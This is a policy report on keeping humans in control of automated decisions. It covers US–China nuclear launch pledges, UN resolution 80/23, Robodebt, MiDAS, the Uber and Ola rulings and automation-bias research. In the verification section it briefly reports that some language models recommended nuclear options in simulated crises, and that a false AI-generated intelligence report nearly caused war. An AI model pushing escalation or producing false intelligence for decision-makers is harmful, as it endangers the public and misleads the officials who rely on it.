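Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's official summary of the meeting, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The next sentence calls for military AI to be developed in a "prudent and responsible manner", but does not reserve any particular decision to humans.

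| Step | US review of 2022 | US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Biden–Xi sentence of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Covered where critical to the president's decision | Not mentioned | Not covered |
| Warning assessment | Covered | Not mentioned | Not covered |
| Advice on options | Covered where critical | Not mentioned | Not covered |
| The order | Covered; the president decides | Assumes that the president decides | Covered |
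| Transmission | Covered where critical | Covered | Not covered |
| Release | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

In the example of the five missiles, the US review requires a person to help judge whether they are real. The Biden–Xi sentence would let software make that judgment alone, write the president's list of options and pass her order to the missile crews, as long as she controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons.

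Even for the order, "control" is less precise than "a human must decide". A government could claim human control over a system that launches automatically unless the president cancels the strike in time. That reading is strained, because someone with only a veto doesn't really control the decision, but the sentence doesn't exclude it. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" to prevent the two countries from using identical words to justify different levels of autonomy (The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*).

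The Chinese government's summary of the Lima meeting included the same commitment, and the General Assembly has since attributed it to both countries. The American side drew broader conclusions from it. At a White House briefing on the day of the meeting, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it the first such statement by the two countries and a foundation for reducing nuclear risk together. He saw no imminent danger that anyone would give AI control of nuclear weapons, but he described a long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field.

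A reporter pointed out that China had refused, weeks earlier, to sign a text on AI and nuclear launches from a conference in Seoul. Sullivan wouldn't say whether China had changed its position. He said only that the agreement was new since the two countries' previous summit. Asked whether Donald Trump, who was about to return to office, would honour it, he said he had no assurances.

### The exchanges of 2026

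Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in September 2026. War on the Rocks (2026), a publication on defence and strategy, quotes both governments' readouts. The Chinese readout affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". The American readout announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next round due by November. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) The Chinese sentence is broader than the one from Lima because it applies to all AI, but it doesn't identify any decision that a person must take.

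The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their agreement to CNBC in the two ways set out at the start of this report. One description covers any military decision that AI makes, and the other covers starting major operations. Bessent also said that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

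A nuclear strike is a major military operation, so even the narrower description would cover the order to launch. If "any military decision" includes judging whether an attack is real, the broader description would also cover warning assessment, which the 2024 sentence does not cover. But Bessent spoke of a human being "involved", a low standard that an officer could meet by forwarding the software's warning without reading it.

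No text settles such questions. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. On the Chinese side, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's general call for human control of AI but nothing about military decisions. It uses the words "the two sides agreed" for an action plan on the countries' general relationship, but presents the remark on AI as Xi's alone.

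That difference may only reflect what each government wanted to publicise. Trump said both leaders wanted AI regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports. The governments also had not yet settled the details of the incident channel they had agreed on in September.

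Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a written declaration in Shenzhen on the same day. The two sentences on nuclear weapons in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) repeat that nuclear war must never be fought and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Neither mentions AI or who decides on a launch. The presidents set no timetable for the dialogue, and Putin said that the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

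The sentence from Lima is therefore still the best US–China text to cite on nuclear launches. Neither the declaration nor Xinhua's account of the November meeting repeats or withdraws it. Anyone citing Bessent should present his remarks as one minister's description of a conversation.

### General Assembly resolution 80/23

Mexico proposed the resolution, which the General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025. It concerns the systems through which governments command their nuclear forces, known as nuclear command, control and communications. The preamble warns that AI could shorten the time for a decision and produce false or misleading outputs. The resolution then does four things:

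- It *demands* that human control and oversight be maintained over these systems, including those that use AI.
- It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to inform other states voluntarily about how they apply them.
- It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures.
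- It puts the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, which began in September 2026.

The demand probably applies to most of the six steps, though the resolution doesn't define the systems or mention early-warning satellites. Its standard is mostly human oversight, so a person need not make each decision. The passage on initiating decisions comes closest to reserving a decision to humans, but it only recommends what states should put in their own policies. An arrangement in which software recommends a strike and a president approves it at once would probably satisfy the whole resolution. The resolution isn't legally binding, despite the word "demands".

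The UN General Assembly's voting record shows that 118 states voted for the resolution, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026).

The United States voted against the resolution, although its 2022 policy goes further on several steps. The vote is therefore weak evidence that the country wants machines to launch nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association considers the vote consistent with Trump's aim of American dominance in AI.

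France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), which it delivered for itself, Britain and the United States, addressed the nuclear resolutions as a group. The three countries said they shared the goal of a world without nuclear weapons and that the NPT remained the foundation for reaching it. A resolution that places human control in a text about total elimination was likely to be awkward for them, since supporting the safeguard would also mean accepting a view of disarmament.

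Some states that did not oppose the text had doubts too. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of the committee that first approved it, three delegations explained their votes:

- **Egypt** voted in favour but regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition, and that the nuclear-weapon states had turned their backs despite Mexico's attempts to find common ground.
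- **Switzerland** also voted in favour. It said that the text ignored what is specific to human control over nuclear weapons, lacked concrete plans for follow-up and could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.
- **Japan** abstained because it wanted a better balance between the risks and opportunities of AI.

The Swiss criticism is the most useful to a drafter. The resolution uses the same words for human control over a radar and human control over a launch order, although the two are different.

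### Russia and the Perimeter system

The resolution's preamble notes that China, the United States, France and Britain have affirmed human control, and urges other states to make similar affirmations. Russia is not among the four. In a 2025 statement to the UN, Russia said it attached great importance to military AI and wanted a substantive discussion of it. It pointed to the expert group on autonomous weapons, which has so far concentrated on how weapons select and attack targets.

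Russia's published nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, reserves the order to a person by giving the president the decision to use nuclear weapons. Like the Biden–Xi sentence, that rule doesn't reserve the other five steps to people, and it doesn't mention AI.

Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s that Western writers call the Dead Hand, makes Russia's position harder to assess. It was meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. Most of what the public knows about it comes from former Soviet officers and the researchers who interviewed them. By their accounts, leaders would switch the system on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the high command, a small crew in a protected bunker received authority to launch. The crew could fire rockets that broadcast launch orders to the remaining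 missiles.

The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. Russia has not published how the system works today or whether it uses AI.

If those accounts are right, the crew was in the loop, because nothing would launch without it. But sensors, not a person, determined when the crew received authority to launch. Russia could argue that humans controlled the decision twice, when the leaders activated the system and when the crew fired the rockets. A critic could answer that the leaders decided before any attack had happened, and that a crew cut off from the outside world could not check whether one had. A commitment to human control needs to specify whether a decision made in advance counts. UNESCO's clause on life and death also doesn't specify this.

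### Can anyone verify the pledges?

An inspector can count missile silos in satellite photographs, but to verify a pledge about AI, she would have to examine software inside another country's command centres. That country has strong military reasons to refuse, and its engineers could replace the software after she left. War on the Rocks notes that the September 2026 arrangements include no verification or enforcement, and that AI is hard to bring under arms control because cheating is difficult to detect and states don't want to disclose what their systems can do.

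The Biden–Xi pledge does not cover warning or advice, so software could still lead a state that keeps the pledge into nuclear war. The same article describes research in which some language models, including China's DeepSeek, were more inclined to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. Simulations may predict real behaviour poorly, and an officer can reject a model's advice. By the article's account, Washington and Beijing also came close to war in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran, because of an intelligence report that AI had produced and that was false. That report concerned the kind of information a president receives before making a decision.

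Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must remain with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. The Straits Times cites Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who considers the 2024 statement an important point of agreement but has found signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

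Defenders reply that the pledges should not be judged as arms control. War on the Rocks treats the 2026 arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Several precedents date from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Washington used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two governments agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and in 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the centers' role to cyber incidents.

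Such measures can also fail when they are most needed. Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement in 2023, the year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer calls from their American counterparts about a balloon over the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. An incident involving a nuclear command network might leave only minutes to respond.

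Confidence-building is a stronger argument for the incident channel than for the pledge on launches. If an AI system probes a nuclear network by accident, the government responsible can explain by phone what happened before the other side retaliates, and neither government has to inspect anything. The defenders also argue that a departure from agreed behaviour can serve as an early warning. That works when ships manoeuvre too close to each other, because each navy can see the other's ships, but no foreign government can see whether an officer or a program judged a missile warning.

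A pledge on launches can still help an official inside a government who objects to automating part of the process and can quote it, but it would be more useful if it covered the steps before the order. Jiang has proposed a ban on AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals. Both proposals would still let a government use software to assess its own missile warnings. A further sentence could prevent this by requiring an officer to check the original sensor data before anyone tells the president that an attack is under way.

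## Choosing between a human decision before the act and human review afterwards

The rules described so far either require a human decision beforehand or grant human review on appeal. If software wrongly proposes to stop a woman's benefit, an official who has to decide beforehand can prevent the loss. Review on appeal can only restore the money later, and only if she complains.

| Form | Where it applies |
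|---|---|
| Prior human decision | Italy's rule for judges; California's rule on denying care; Levels III and IV in Canada; German officials' discretionary decisions; UNESCO's paragraph 26, at least for irreversible effects |
| Human review on appeal | GDPR Article 22(3), when a company relies on contract or consent; the UK's Article 22C |
| Both | The Platform Work Directive's rule on suspending and dismissing workers |
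| Neither | Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for most high-risk systems; the US directive on autonomous weapons, for individual attacks |

### Laws that grant only review

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms such as Instagram and YouTube, lets software remove a post, suspend an account or cut off a user's advertising income before anyone has looked at the case. Article 20 then gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

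"Supervision" is a loose enough standard that software could draft the answer to every complaint and a trained employee could approve the drafts, as long as she contributes enough that the decision isn't solely automated. A user whose complaint is rejected can go to a certified dispute body, but its decisions don't bind the platform.

Brazil's data protection law of 2018 gives people a right to have solely automated decisions that affect their interests reviewed. As first enacted, Article 20 required a natural person to do the reviewing. A provisional measure removed that requirement in December 2018, and Congress then added a similar one. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it in July 2019, and Congress let the veto stand. He argued that the requirement would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would reduce the supply of credit.

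Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law no longer reserves the decision to humans, so a bank can answer a complaint by running the application through software again. If the second run uses the same data and rules, it will repeat every error they caused.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it took effect. The governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), someone who is refused a job, loan, home or similar opportunity can ask for "meaningful human review", which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, and must look at the primary evidence and not default to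 the software's output.

Colorado's right to human review applies whenever software *materially influenced* the decision, even if a person made it. If a recruiter read a job applicant's file alongside a software-generated score, the applicant would have a right to a review in Colorado, but not under GDPR Article 22 or the EU AI Act.

Whether she gets the review depends on what "commercially reasonable" means. Draft rules of 6 October, described in Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), list factors such as how large the harm is, whether it can be reversed, what the review would cost and how large the company is. The draft presumes that a review is reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as food, shelter or required medical care. A company could rebut that presumption by showing that a review is technically or financially impossible, or could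 not change the outcome.

The Act leaves out some of the decisions where a review would matter most. It exempts hospitals and health insurers covered by the federal health privacy law, except when they act as employers, so a patient whose insurer refuses to cover treatment can't use it. According to Mondaq, the state's Department of Law does not consider state and local governments covered either, although the Act lists public benefits among its subjects. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation he thinks is fixable, unless it was knowing or repeated.

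### How many errors each form leaves

Suppose a lender's software refuses *N* applicants, and a share *e* of the refusals are wrong. Let *a* be the chance that a wrongly refused applicant contests the decision, and *r* the chance that the review then corrects it. Review on appeal leaves this many wrong refusals standing:

N·e·(1 − a·r)

If a person has to decide each case before the refusal goes out, and catches a share *d* of the errors, the number left is:

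N·e·(1 − d)

The two results are equal when d = a·r. This break-even point doesn't depend on how many decisions there are or how often the software is wrong, although both affect how much is at stake.

With 10,000 refusals and an error rate of 10%, 1,000 people are wrongly refused. If 20% of them appeal and reviewers correct 80% of those cases, a·r is 16%, so appeals correct 160 wrongful refusals and leave 840. If loan officers instead check every refusal and catch 40% of the errors, 600 are left. But if they catch only 10%, 900 are left, which is worse than the appeals system. The next section covers the evidence on how large *d* is.

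A person who corrects some errors may also introduce others, for example by lending to people who can't repay, so both *d* and *r* should be net figures. The lender can also combine the two forms. If the chance of a successful appeal stays the same after a human decision, 504 of the 600 errors (84%) remain.

A wrong refusal does harm while the appeal is pending, which the first formula ignores. Let *h* be the share of the full harm that a wrong refusal does before someone corrects it. Review then leaves as much harm as N·e·(1 − a·r·(1 − h)) uncorrected refusals would do, and the break-even point falls to d = a·r·(1 − h). If the delay does a quarter of the full harm, loan officers need to catch only 12% of the errors to match the appeals system.

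If the harm is irreversible, *h* is 1 and the break-even point is zero. An appeal then does not help the person affected, so a human decision before the act is better even if it catches only a few errors.

In Colorado, a company has 30 days to tell someone about an adverse outcome and, under the draft rules, another 45 to complete a review she requests. She may therefore wait 75 days even if she requests the review the day she hears, and the Act does not suspend the refusal in the meantime. By then, a woman who was wrongly refused a flat will probably have had to live somewhere else.

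Requiring a human decision before the act also delays everyone whose case a person has to read. If the lender's staff take three days, applicants whose cases would have been decided correctly without them also wait three days.

**The cost of staff.** Suppose 5% of the 9,000 correctly refused applicants also appeal. That makes 450 appeals, plus 200 from people wrongly refused.

| | Review on appeal | Prior human decision |
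|---|---|---|
| Cases a person reads | 650 | 10,000 |
| Time per case | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total staff time | 650 hours | 1,667 hours |
| Wrong refusals left | 840 | 600 |

A human decision before the act corrects 240 more errors than review afterwards but takes 1,017 more hours, or about four and a quarter hours per additional error corrected. That seems like little time if a wrong refusal leaves someone without a home, but a lot if it only leaves her without a store card.

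The lender pays for the hours but bears little of the harm from a wrong refusal, so it may choose appeals even where having a human decide first would be better overall. Companies' complaints about cost should be answered with figures like these. In Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the US Chamber of Commerce objected that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses, and listed human review among the duties with the highest impact. An analysis that counted only the hours would be incomplete, because it would leave out the harm from wrong decisions.

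### What appeals data can and can't tell a drafter

Some of the best public data on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's Medicare insurance. These plans often require a doctor to get approval before a treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. The American Hospital Association's *KFF* (2025) reported nearly the same shares for 2023, at 11.7% and 81.7%.

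Multiplying the 2024 shares shows that appeals overturned about 9% of all denials, or roughly 380,000. The value of a·r is still unknown, because it depends on the share of *wrong* denials that someone contests, and nobody knows how many of the 4.1 million denials were wrong. Appeals could have corrected anywhere from 9% of the errors, if every denial was wrong, to all of them, if only the overturned denials were.

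A high success rate doesn't show that most denials are wrong either, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The observed rates can be far from *a* and *r*. In the lender example, an outsider would see that 6.5% of refused applicants appealed and about 25% of those appeals succeeded, although *a* is 20% and *r* is 80%.

The figures also don't isolate the effect of software, because insurers use AI to review some requests and KFF doesn't separate automated denials from those that people made. KFF also points out that an appeal may succeed because the doctor supplies a document missing from the original request, in which case the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available.

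Appeal rates and success rates vary widely even within one programme, so a drafter can't safely borrow *a* or *r* from another organisation. Patients and doctors contested 1.6% of denials by Kaiser's plans and 19.9% of those by CVS Health's. Among the insurers that KFF compared, the share of appeals that succeeded ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. In the government's own Medicare insurance, which requires approval for far fewer services, people appealed 6.4% of denials in 2022, and 28.7% of those appeals succeeded.

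To estimate the error rate, someone has to examine a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed. The inspector general of the US health department did this for 250 Medicare Advantage denials from one week in June 2019, and reported in 2022 that 13% of such denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. A law that relies on appeals could require a similar sample every year.

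### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, recovered supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported.

Suppose she earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging put her income at A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported none, and the software then calculated a debt.

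Officials had previously investigated such discrepancies themselves, partly by asking employers. From 2016 the department dropped most of those checks and left people to prove the figures wrong, often with payslips several years old. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The government acknowledged in early 2017 that about a fifth of the people who received the first letters owed nothing.

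The error rate was far higher if unlawful debts count as errors. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaging alone could not establish a debt. A judge of that court later found that the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Refunds began in 2020, about four years after the department automated the process. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

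Some people appealed and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled that averaging a person's income was not enough to prove a debt. The department didn't challenge his ruling, but it kept averaging other people's incomes for more than two and a half years. Each successful appeal corrected one debt, and the department did not reopen other debts based on the same mistake.

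Having officials decide first would have helped only if they had looked at other evidence. If they had just applied the averaging formula, they would have produced the same debts more slowly.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported, sometimes after spreading a worker's earnings evenly over several weeks, much as Robodebt did. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she didn't answer within ten days, the software could find that she had committed fraud.

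The penalty could be four times the benefit, and the agency collected it from people's wages and tax refunds. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. But the agency sent many notices to online accounts that people had stopped checking, so those people learned of the finding only when the agency took their money. For someone who never saw the notice, *a* was close to zero.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from the two years in which the software had worked alone on many cases:

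| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier, partial review of the fully automated findings put the error rate at 93%. According to the agency's later figures, the software alone wrongly accused people in about 34,000 cases.

The gap between the two rows suggests that people prevented many errors, but it doesn't measure *d*, because the cases that reached an employee may have differed from the rest. Wrongly accusing people of fraud in 44% of the cases staff handle is also still a serious problem.

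Michigan stopped the fully automated findings in 2015 and had refunded about $21 million by 2017. People who wanted damages for lost homes and ruined credit had to sue. A court approved a $20 million settlement in early 2024, more than ten years after the agency switched MiDAS on.

### Which form suits which decision

The case for a human decision before the act is strongest when a later correction can't undo the harm. Withdrawing a patient's ventilator is the clearest example, but a few months without benefit payments can have permanent effects too. A prior decision also matters when the harm would happen before a review could finish. If a family must leave its flat on Friday, a review that takes 45 days comes too late to help, even if the landlord could in theory give the flat back.

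A system of appeals also favours people who know how to complain. A retired lawyer will probably contest a wrong refusal, but someone who is ill, doesn't read the language well or has moved house may not. Welfare agencies make decisions about many such people. The average value of *a* hides this difference. If half the applicants appeal 35% of wrong decisions and the other half appeal 5%, the average is 20%, but people in the second group are one-seventh as likely to contest an error. When a human decides before the act, applicants don't have to request human attention to their case.

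Human review afterwards is easier to justify when there are very many decisions and each error does little harm. Large platforms make millions of moderation decisions a day, and most users would rather have a wrongly removed holiday photo restored the next day than wait a week for someone to approve it. Requiring a person to approve each post could also lead a platform to hire thousands of people who approve posts without really checking them.

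Its defenders also argue that software is more consistent than people. Fifty loan officers may treat the same application differently, while a program applies one rule to everyone. That is an advantage if the rule is sound, but Robodebt applied the same mistake to hundreds of thousands of people.

The best argument for review is that a reviewer may pay closer attention because she has more reason to expect a mistake. Almost one in three of the lender's appeals (200 of 650) involves an error, compared with one in ten of its 10,000 refusals. The reviewer also has the applicant's explanation of what went wrong, which the software lacked. These advantages could make *r* much higher than *d*, though a high *r* helps only the people who appeal.

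When a decision would end someone's income, housing or medical care, a drafter should normally require a human to make it before it takes effect. Human review afterwards is probably enough when a decision is easy to reverse and people readily contest it. Many decisions fall between these cases, and a combination of the two approaches may suit them better.

### Mixed designs

The most common combination requires a human decision only for refusals. Under California's SB 1120, software may not deny a treatment as medically unnecessary, though the law probably allows it to approve one. In a federal trial that began in January 2026, companies use AI to help check requests for certain services under government-run Medicare in six states. The agency running the trial has said that licensed clinicians, not machines, decide when a request fails to meet the coverage rules.

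If the lender receives 50,000 applications and the software approves 40,000, its staff need to read only the other 10,000. Approved applicants get the news at once. But an approval can also be wrong, as in Bygrave's example of a smaller loan on worse terms. A drafter can deal with this by treating an offer below what the applicant asked for as a refusal.

Other designs change one of the terms in the formula:

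- **Send borderline cases to a person.** The bank with a cut-off score of 90 could let software decide below 80 and above 95, and have a loan officer decide the rest. The woman with a score of 86 would then get a human decision. This saves time if most errors are near the cut-off, but a mistaken record that drags someone's score down to 60 would escape the check.
- **Suspend the decision during an appeal.** If a benefit continues until the review is over, the delay does little harm and *h* is close to zero. This works for taking something away. It doesn't work for someone who has just applied, because she has nothing yet to keep.
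- **Review every refusal automatically within a few days.** This makes *a* equal to 1, so it protects people who would never complain. If reviewers still corrected 80% of errors, only 200 of the lender's 1,000 would remain. They probably wouldn't, because they would face 10,000 mostly correct refusals and have no explanation from the applicant.
- **Act first in an emergency.** The police may do this with live facial recognition under the EU AI Act, as long as they request authorisation within 24 hours. The check then happens without anyone having to complain.

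California's new privacy regulations, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, combine the two approaches differently. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, a business that uses software for significant decisions must either let people opt out and use an alternative process, or let them appeal to a person with authority to overturn the result. The rules apply only where the software decides without human involvement, and they exempt some tools for assessing job and college applicants, provided they work and don't unlawfully discriminate.

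The California opt-out works like a prior human decision if the alternative process is a human one, but only for people who ask. They have to distrust the software before it has done anything to them, and few people are likely to. Because the business can offer the appeal instead of the opt-out, it can pick whichever fewer people will use.

None of these designs deals with the problem that Carney's ruling exposed in Australia. To deal with it, a rule on appeals must also require that, when a review finds an error that could affect other people, the organisation finds and corrects their cases, whether or not they complained.

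## Checking that the human actually decides

Requiring a human to decide before an action is taken protects people only if that human notices errors. Someone who signs whatever the software produces will not catch any, even if the law clearly reserves the decision to her.

### The legal tests

Under the Article 29 Working Party's test for Article 22 of the GDPR, the person reviewing an automated decision must have the authority and competence to change it, consider all the relevant data, and do more than routinely apply the software's output. A bank probably fails this test if its clerk occasionally reverses a decision but routinely signs all the others.

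Under the 2017 draft, reviewers were supposed to consider "all the available input and output data", according to the law firm Allen & Overy. The final wording, "all the relevant data", can include facts the software never had, such as the applicant's stay in hospital. Allen & Overy also warned that few people are qualified to fully assess how an algorithm works. But a loan officer doesn't need to know how the software weighed a payment to find out that it was never late.

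The guidelines also tell companies to use the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing to record how far people take part in a decision and at what stage. An investigator can compare that record with what the staff do.

The UK statute now uses the words "no meaningful human involvement". The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published its first detailed interpretation of the new rules as a draft on 31 March 2026, according to Inside Privacy. Its previous guidance remains available until it finalises the draft (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). Under a reading of the UK test published by Chambers, a legal directory, the human must take an active and genuine part, have authority to change the outcome, and be able to influence the decision before it takes effect. On that reading, an automated refusal doesn't become a human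 decision because a person reviews it on appeal a month later.

A&O Shearman reports that the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment software and found that they often relied on it without effective human oversight. The regulator's draft impact assessment, ICO (2026), also mentions evidence that organisations apply the standard inconsistently.

### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers, supported by the App Drivers and Couriers Union, had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One case tested whether Uber's staff really made the decisions to dismiss drivers.

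Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for fraud and told them that the decision was final. Its messages to three of them didn't say what they had done. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that software first applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to look at facts beyond the software's signal. WageIndicator's *March 2021* adds that both employees had to agree before Uber closed an account.

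On paper, this process meets the Working Party's test, and the lower court had accepted the human part in 2021. The appeal court overturned that finding, as Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' side, recounts. Several facts counted against Uber in the three drivers' cases:

- Uber didn't explain how its employees had influenced the decisions.
- The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or asked for their side.
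- The messages named no specific conduct.
- Uber's own privacy statement said that it made automated decisions when it deactivated users for fraud.

WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team spoke to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", as Biber (2024) translates it in *Between Humans and Machines*. She notes that the judges also considered the risk team's location in Kraków.

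The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, and the court found that the interview made real human intervention plausible.

The ruling is mainly about proof. The court found that Uber couldn't show what difference the employees in Kraków made, not that they never opened a file. The interview is also indirect evidence, because an employee could listen to a driver and still close the account just because the software had flagged it. A company that wants to rely on its reviewers should keep records of what they looked at and when they disagreed with the software.

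Ola had less room to argue that humans made its decisions, because its privacy policy said that it made automated decisions without human intervention. Its UK drivers wanted information about their fraud probability scores, their "earning profiles" and how the app allocated rides. WageIndicator reports that the court ordered Ola to explain enough for the drivers to understand or challenge the decisions. Across the three judgments, the court treated assigning rides, calculating prices and rating drivers as automated decisions, according to Biber.

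In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) criticises the court for limiting the GDPR's right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, so that the driver who got an interview got no explanation. A company can escape both the prohibition and the duty to explain by adding just enough human involvement, even if the software plays a crucial part. Metikoš prefers the position of the Austrian data protection authority, which granted an explanation in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated.

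Uber was slow to comply. In October 2023 the court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### What experiments have found

Psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s, at first mostly in aviation. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some students had an automated aid that failed to report certain events, and they responded correctly to 59% of those events. Students who had only the gauges responded correctly to 97%.

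In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. If that holds for office work, Uber's two-person rule adds less protection than it seems to. Warning overseers about the bias might satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act but may not help much.

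For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI system or one programmed to be fair. The researchers then held interviews and workshops with participants, and consulted policymakers and experts on fair AI.

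The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. The fair system reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team behind the study. The EU Policy Lab (2024) had earlier reported that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. So a manager who looked only at how often overseers departed from the recommendations might have thought they were checking carefully, even though they were no more likely to reject biased advice than fair advice. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and they needed guidance on when to override.

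In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people screen CVs for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time.

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each received 20 hours of training in AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six pieces of advice. Those doctors' diagnostic scores averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was small and used written cases, but it directly measured how doctors responded to wrong advice.

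None of these studies gives a lender a value for *d*, the share of errors its own staff would catch. Kaya and Bogers (2026) point out that comparisons of the fairness of human, AI and combined hiring decisions are still scarce. An organisation has to measure *d* with its own staff and kinds of case.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies and found that they depend on oversight that the evidence suggests people can't reliably provide. He argued that the policies still reassure the public that someone is in control, which lets an agency adopt software it would otherwise struggle to defend. When the software harms someone, the blame may fall on a front-line employee instead of the agency or the vendor.

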